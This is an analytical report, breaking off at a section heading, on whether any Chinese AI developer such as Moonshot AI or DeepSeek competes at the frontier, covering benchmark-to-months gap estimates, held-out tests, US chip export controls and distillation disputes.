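# Does China have an AI lab that competes at the frontier? Model tests, computing power, domestic chips and distillation

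## What counts as a frontier lab, and which Chinese developers are candidates

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a developer that repeatedly produces such models. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most frontier models as of late 2026, and Elon Musk's xAI is usually ranked close behind them. China has far more developers of large models than the United States, and several of them release models that score close to the American ones. In July 2026, people began to openly dispute whether any of these Chinese developers is a frontier lab.

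On 16 July Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released a language model called Kimi K3. Two days later Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now approaching "a matter of weeks". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model close to the American best for at least another six months.

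On 23 July, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed K3 "significantly below" the leading models at hacking tasks. White House officials accused Moonshot of building K3 by copying the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China remained six to eight months behind and was becoming more reliant on American technology.

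These positions conflict less than they seem to. Fedasiuk judged the general level of a model on sale, the testers measured a single skill and called their results preliminary, and the White House described how Moonshot had obtained its results. K3 could have come within weeks of the American models on general tests while trailing them badly at hacking and owing part of its performance to Anthropic. Fedasiuk was also less certain than his report's title suggests. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he told Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*.

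### How developers build these models

A large language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, and training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Post-training covers all later training, mainly fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks such as repairing a faulty program and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

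A developer can produce a new flagship model through post-training, without another round of pre-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI launched in October 2026, is K3 with much more post-training. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Frequent releases are therefore weak evidence that a developer has the resources for many large pre-training runs.

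The calculation behind all this runs on accelerators, chips built for AI work such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. "Compute" means either the computing power available to a developer or the total calculation spent on a model. Researchers measure the total in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they often estimate it for pre-training with a rule of thumb:

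C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters used for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, every parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out the correction. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

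The qualification "in use for each token" matters because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. In this design, much of the network is split into blocks called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, the next-largest Chinese model compared in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The total determines how much memory the model needs, but it isn't enough to work out how much compute Moonshot used on it. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, while a single Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs a cluster of accelerators just to load it.

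Moonshot nonetheless lets anyone download K3. It is an open-weight model, which means the developer has published its parameters, or weights, so that others can run and alter the model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their flagship models closed and sell access to them. Outsiders can therefore see the size and design of many Chinese models but have to estimate those of the closed American ones.

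Distillation, which comes up throughout the dispute, means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgments of another, the teacher.

### Four tests of a frontier lab

The term "frontier lab" combines four things that a developer can have separately: released models that perform at the top level, a record of reaching new capabilities first, enough compute to stay at the top, and independence from other labs' models.

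Released models are the easiest to check, since anyone can ask a Chinese and an American system the same questions, but the result depends on when they are compared. In July, K3 ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because American developers had released newer models, not because K3 had become worse. A developer passes this test only if its next models return to the leading group, which is why the definition above includes the word "repeatedly".

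Matching a level that someone else has reached is easier than reaching it first. The follower knows that the goal is attainable, can study the leader's product, and can skip approaches that others have abandoned. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that Chinese developers had shown they could catch up, but that the question was whether they could "innovate something new beyond the frontier", according to Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, American developers produced every model at the frontier from 2023 until the months before K3. Public rankings don't fully show who is first, however, because a lab may use a model internally for months before it sells access, or never sell it.

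Whether a developer can repeat a good result depends on its compute. Experiments, training the final model and serving customers all compete for the same chips. In June 2026, before K3 appeared, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that some analysts thought better benchmark scores did not show that China had solved this problem. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to preserve capacity for existing customers, Duncan wrote in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. A shortage of chips for serving users does not prove a shortage for training, but a company that must ration service will find it harder to expand training. Fedasiuk told Duncan that if Chinese models kept improving, the contest would shift from building frontier capability to deploying it.

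Independence concerns where a model's abilities come from. American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so on a large scale. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who doubts that distillation can explain away K3's performance. The question matters for forecasts because a developer that relies on a stronger model's answers is tied to the leader's pace and may falter if the leader cuts off access. Using published ideas does not count against a developer's independence, since every lab does it, including the American ones.

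How much each test counts depends on who is asking. A business choosing a model to run on its own servers can judge only the quality of the released models, while a government checking whether its export controls are working also has to look at compute and independence.

### US export controls on chips

The compute available to Chinese developers depends heavily on American trade rules. Washington introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, when some experts believed American technology was at least three years ahead, as Chow recalls. The rules set thresholds for how fast a chip calculates and how fast it connects to other chips. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 and H100 to China without a licence. The rules also restricted the machines Chinese factories would need to make comparable chips.

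Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with connections slow enough to fall just outside the export-control thresholds. In October 2023 the US government changed the thresholds to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for the Chinese market, the H20. In December 2024 the government extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that accelerators need, which made it harder for Chinese chip designers to complete their own products.

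The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. But in July 2026 an official told lawmakers that very few of the newly permitted chips had gone to China, Duncan reported.

Smugglers have also brought restricted Nvidia chips into China through extensive networks despite the controls, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. McGuire told Froman that the White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American accelerators in Thailand. If that is right, K3 is evidence of both Moonshot's skill and weak enforcement, and a poor guide to what the company could do with only the chips it can legally buy.

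### The Chinese developers

The American companies at the frontier are either venture-backed start-ups that build AI models or large technology groups. Their Chinese rivals have more varied origins, as Gul points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026). Four of the main candidates were founded to make AI models, or nearly so.

DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund that trades by mathematical models, but it now takes money from outside investors. By early November 2026 it had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly 15 billion dollars) in a second funding round led by the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. Its large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has been on general release since August. The newer V4.1-Flash, a smaller mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters, beats K3 on several benchmarks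 in DeepSeek's own tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). An October update made V4.1-Flash faster and its answers shorter.

Moonshot AI raised 2 billion dollars at a valuation above 20 billion in May 2026, two months before it released Kimi K3, as Gordon reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The company's flagship is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it first offered through its own paid service, with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November.

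Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, spun out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its current flagship model is GLM-5.3, from August 2026. MiniMax builds the M series of language models and also video generators. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they can raise money from the public, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could do at that time.

The other candidates are large companies that pay for AI out of existing businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, the best known of their model families, and previewed its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, in July 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao language models and Seedance, which Gul counts among the most capable video generators. Tencent develops the Hunyuan models and also finances DeepSeek. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and Gul writes that the company trained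 it entirely on Chinese chips.

Other developers could be added to the list. Xiaomi, known for its phones, began its MiMo series only in 2025. By October 2026, Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the strongest rivals that K3.1 Pro had overtaken. Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and others also have their own model families.

Gul sees this breadth as a strength. He thinks no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders on every measure, but many could each win at something, as ByteDance has in video, and the failure of one or two would not remove China from the frontier. This argument is about the country, and it does little to show that any one of these companies is a frontier lab. Having so many developers may even make that less likely, because a dozen companies that each train a large model have to divide a limited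 stock of chips and experienced researchers.

### Main releases, January 2025 to October 2026

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, brought Chinese AI to worldwide attention in January 2025 and set off a steep fall in American technology shares. The table lists R1 and the most important releases since. The DeepSeek dates come from the company's release list for software developers (DeepSeek, 2025).

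| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 (preview) |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Meituan | LongCat 2.0 |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 |
| July 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) |
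| August 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 |
| 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (general release) |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The leading Chinese developer has changed during this period. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. According to CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model from any country in June 2026. K3 overtook it a month later. Moonshot has thus led the Chinese field at least twice, with models released eight months apart. But leading within China is a lower standard than the test of top-level releases. CAISI found that K2 Thinking lagged behind the leading American models.

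## What benchmark scores say about the gap

Researchers measure how far one model lags behind another by giving both the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The scores are percentages, but most people who ask about China want the gap in months. To convert scores into months, researchers need a common scale for models and a record of how fast the leaders have climbed it, and they must choose which two dates to compare. Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models between six weeks and eleven months behind. Much of that spread comes from differences in the conversion method and the choice of tasks.

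### From scores to months

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The US government's testing body, CAISI, treats models as the test-takers and uses the simplest version of the method:

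p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Because each task has its own difficulty, models can be compared on one scale even if they took partly different tests.

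The formula also implies that a given lead in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI (2026) scores the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task where V4 Pro has even odds, GPT-5.5 therefore has odds of about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. If V4 Pro solves a task once in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 should solve it about six times in ten. But if V4 Pro solves a task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can only improve to 99.6%, so the same difference in ability barely changes the score on an easy test.

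Dates come in at the next step, and there are two ways to use them. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the level that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If the leader is ahead by Δ points, then roughly:

backward-looking gap = Δ ÷ the leader's past rate of progress

forward-looking gap = Δ ÷ the follower's future rate of progress

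The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal if both sides improve at the same steady pace. If the follower improves more slowly, the forward-looking gap is longer. Most published figures for "months behind" use the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one depends on the follower's future pace, which can only be forecast.

The measured lag also depends on which of the leader's models it is counted from. Developers release models at intervals, and a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's models. The lag is longest when counted from the weaker of the two and shortest from the stronger. The blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a line through each side's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which treats both sides alike but can hide a sudden change of pace.

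### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro soon after DeepSeek released the preview in April 2026. The agency used nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each area counted equally, as did each benchmark within an area. For tasks that require a model to work as an agent, running commands and editing files over many steps, CAISI put every model in the same agent software and capped the tokens each could use. It ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out a faulty set-up.

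To compare the two countries over time, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks and fitted trend lines through each country's successive leading models. V4 Pro performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

GPT-5.5 came out one day before the V4 preview, so the American frontier had risen by roughly 460 points between August and April, or about 55 points a month. CAISI gives a margin of error of ±28 points on each of the two scores, equivalent to about two weeks of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks can change the estimate of the gap much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's benchmarks therefore give estimates of V4 Pro's lag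 that differ by six months.

### Public and held-out tests

One possible reason for the disagreement is contamination. Benchmark questions that are on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. A developer can also train on tasks that closely resemble a popular benchmark without copying any of its questions. Both raise the score more than they raise the general ability it is supposed to measure. Testers guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep secret.

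CAISI's suite for V4 Pro included two such benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and the new version must then pass hidden checks. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a set that the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, has shown to few outsiders. The table also includes Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested two months later, but not on ARC-AGI-2.

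| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 74% | 75% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | public | 74% | 75% | 81% |
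| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench (software porting) | held-out | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | held-out | 46% | not tested | 79% |

V4 Pro is at most seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public science, mathematics and software tests, but 34 and 33 points behind on the two held-out tests.

Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, because no model can lead by 30 points on a test where the weaker model scores 96%. Comparing the odds of success corrects for some of this. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-Bench Verified and 2.7 times on GPQA-Diamond, but about 4.5 times on both held-out tests, so the ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference. All these ratios are below 14 because every benchmark contains some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can.

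Contamination may not account for the rest, since V4 Pro also trails by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public benchmark. CAISI had found something similar with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. That model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, but was far behind on public tests that require many steps of work. Long, unfamiliar tasks seem difficult for Chinese models whether or not the questions are secret.

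American models can also do better on public tests than on secret ones. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 87% to GPT-5.5's 81% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 61% to GPT-5.5's 78% on the secret PortBench. The CAISI results are good evidence that familiar public tests understate the gap, but they can't separate the effect of training on those tests from that of harder and longer tasks.

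CAISI also disagreed with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released three weeks to two months earlier. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

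The April and June evaluations used different tests, so the drop in the lag from eight months to six may not reflect progress. The June evaluation, of GLM-5.2, left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly in April, and added a new hacking benchmark. On PortBench, which both evaluations included, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which tests to report. In July 2026, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model on general sale, on only 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. None covered long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and the list included very little serious mathematics. The results support the claim that K3 was close to the American models at coding, but not that it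 was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An American agency as examiner

A Chinese developer has reason to distrust CAISI's results. The agency belongs to the US Department of Commerce, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and nobody outside can inspect PortBench's questions. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

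CAISI says it committed to its suite of benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. If so, it could not have run many tests and kept only those on which DeepSeek did badly. But an agency that commits in advance can still choose, in good faith, kinds of work at which American models happen to be strong. CAISI also downloads Chinese models to its own servers but reaches American ones through commercial cloud services, so the secret tasks leave CAISI's systems only when it tests an American model. CAISI nevertheless describes PortBench as uncontaminated.

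CAISI's testing and reporting make deliberate bias less likely. It used a prompt written by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it. It also ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models and found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

Outsiders have also reached similar results. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, wrote the puzzles on which V4 Pro trailed by 33 points. Epoch AI, which has no part in the government's testing, puts V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5 on its own index, which implies a lag at least as long as the eight months CAISI estimated. CAISI's table largely matches the view of Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Yu considers Chinese models broadly comparable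 with foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

### Kimi K3: from six weeks to eleven months

K3 brought the disagreement over methods into the open. Within days of its release in July 2026, scaling01 had calculated its distance from the American frontier in several ways:

| Scale and method | Gap in months |
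|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back to the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, looking back along fitted curves | 2.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, looking back to the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, looking back along fitted lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, forward to Claude Mythos Preview at Moonshot's pace | 8.6 |
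| Epoch Capabilities Index, forward to Claude Mythos Preview at China's overall pace | 11 |

The Artificial Analysis index averages benchmark scores using weights the company chooses. K3 scored 57, which put it above Opus 4.8, launched 49 days earlier, and below Fable 5, launched 37 days earlier. Those intervals are the 1.6 and 1.2 months in the table, and interpolating between them gives about 1.5 months. This estimate depends heavily on when Anthropic released its models. If Anthropic had launched Fable 5 two months sooner, the estimated gap would have been larger with the same K3 score.

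The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rests on a version of IRT that works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise as capability grows. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but Epoch AI expects it to saturate quickly. Epoch estimates the difficulties from the results of many models instead of setting them by hand. Good results on harder benchmarks are stronger evidence of general capability, so a model can lead on several easier tests and still have a modest ECI. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model may also get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

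K3 scored between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. That puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, about three times the gap on the Artificial Analysis index.

The main reason is the choice of tasks. By scaling01's count, agent work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. These skills are commercially valuable, and developers can improve them efficiently with reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. ECI also included hard tests such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 reads the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and ECI as a measure of general capability. He also thinks distillation may have helped Chinese models most with everyday usefulness. For a company that wants an agent to do routine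 programming, the six-week gap may well be the relevant one. It is less relevant to whether Moonshot is a frontier lab, because that also depends on how its models handle hard and unfamiliar problems.

The longest estimates are forecasts of when a Chinese developer will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 as part of its Glasswing project. Mythos Preview had no official ECI, so scaling01 estimated it at about 161 by converting figures from Anthropic's version of the index. He then extended the trend of leading Chinese models, which would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the Mythos launch. Moonshot's trend is steeper and would reach 161 on 23 December 2026.

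These forecasts count from April, before K3 existed. The best Chinese models that month had an ECI of about 151, ten points below Mythos Preview. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, gaining ten points takes almost nine months. The forecasts give a longer gap than the other estimates mostly because they compare a more powerful American model with an earlier, weaker Chinese one. They are also uncertain. For the national trend, scaling01's 90% range runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027.

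### The record since 2023

K3 is a single model, and Epoch AI's data show how unusual it was. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 until about the start of 2026, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best Chinese model so far and found the last time the leading American model had been no better. It counted scores less than one point apart as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4.

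Allowing for ties in this way makes the gap look smaller. In a later analysis covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. The lag was four months if an open-weight model counted as having caught up when the older closed model was not significantly better, and six months if it needed a strictly higher score. The average difference over the period was eight points. That equals nearly seven months of progress at the frontier, which Epoch AI finds has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

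The same trend through successive American leaders gives a rough lag for individual Chinese models. The next table shows when the trend passed each model's score. The scores come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, and the lags are calculated from them.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American trend reached this score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2 |
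| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | April 2026 | 149.2 | July 2025 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | September 2025 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | January 2026 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (general release) | August 2026 | 155.2 | December 2025 | 8 |

These lags are approximate. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months. The figure for R1 is the least reliable, since few reasoning models existed when DeepSeek released it. Even so, the table suggests that China hasn't closed the gap steadily. Chinese developers came close with R1, fell back as American companies developed reasoning models further, and regained much of the lost ground in the summer of 2026. Other Chinese developers improved that summer along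 with Moonshot. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came within a point of Moonshot's K3, and DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's score by six points between the preview and the general release.

Epoch gives two reasons why its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder at raising public scores. The index can also only include models that outsiders have tested, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

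In the September ECI data, Moonshot's K3 scored 157.3, slightly above the best models from Google (Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1) and xAI (Grok 4.6, 156.2), but these differences are well within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 162.5. Judged by released models alone, Moonshot was level with Google and xAI that summer, and all three were behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

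### Why a 3% gap is not a short one

Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound negligible. In October 2026, China Daily cited Bloomberg Intelligence as saying that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind the American ones, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence dated the latest fall to September, when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March and called it "effectively closed".

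The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts and how far it is stretched. K3's ECI is 3.2% lower than Fable 5's, yet K3 was about five months behind the American trend. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, is only 22% below Fable 5 on the same scale, despite more than three years of rapid progress between them. V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, which has a different zero point, but the two are 3% apart on the OTIS-AIME mathematics test.

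Converting a percentage gap into a time lag requires knowing how long the leader took to gain its last few points on that test. Near the top of an easy test, three points can represent a great deal of progress or none at all. The gap can also shrink because the leader's score has almost no room left to rise. The figures from Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford show that Chinese models have become competitive on the tests they cover, but they are also consistent with a lag of several months. A fall in the gap from 15% to 3% doesn't mean that four-fifths of the lag has disappeared.

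Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since narrowed to two or three months. The newer estimate is close to the figures for K3 on the Artificial Analysis index and about half of those on ECI.

### Scores since October 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in the autumn of 2026, and the results show how much a model's score depends on the choice of tests. In September, it removed GPQA-Diamond because the best models were scoring close to its maximum, and gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 had scored 57 in July. By late October, it scored 44 on the revised index, according to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026).

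Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, then entered the index in fourth place with 55 points (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It was three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had 53 according to the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026). For a few days, a Chinese model appeared to have overtaken OpenAI's flagship.

On 27 October the company introduced version 5 of the index, in which tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3.1 Pro 46 points on the new version, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57. K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to eleven behind, although neither model had changed. The scores for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, come from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The score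 for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
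| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 32 |

The fall of K3.1 Pro fits the contrast CAISI found between public and held-out tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because Artificial Analysis replaced easier tasks with harder ones at the same time as it made more of them private. It dropped three benchmarks and added long scientific tasks and FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's change, not just whether the program runs. Chinese models can also do very well on private questions. In July, K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work with thousands of input files, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 needed nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

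In October, Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index, which places models from different periods on one continuous scale. On it, K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A lag of about three months is consistent with trailing Opus 5.5 by 12 points, since American scores were rising quickly. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the gap to the top model had grown to 19 points.

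K3.1 Pro is much closer to Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, than to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 25.5%, against 25.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 beat both with 28%. The benchmark company Surge AI tests coding agents on 60 tasks that require an experienced engineer's judgement, such as choosing a design or noticing a hidden risk. On these tasks, K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both scored 16.7% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 31.1% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 45.6%.

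## What government hacking tests and long tasks show

Chinese models tend to trail further on long tasks than on question sets. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5% in CAISI's tests, although the two scored almost the same on general knowledge. In 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested how far Chinese models get when they attack a whole simulated company network on their own.

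### Why long tasks are stronger evidence but cover fewer skills

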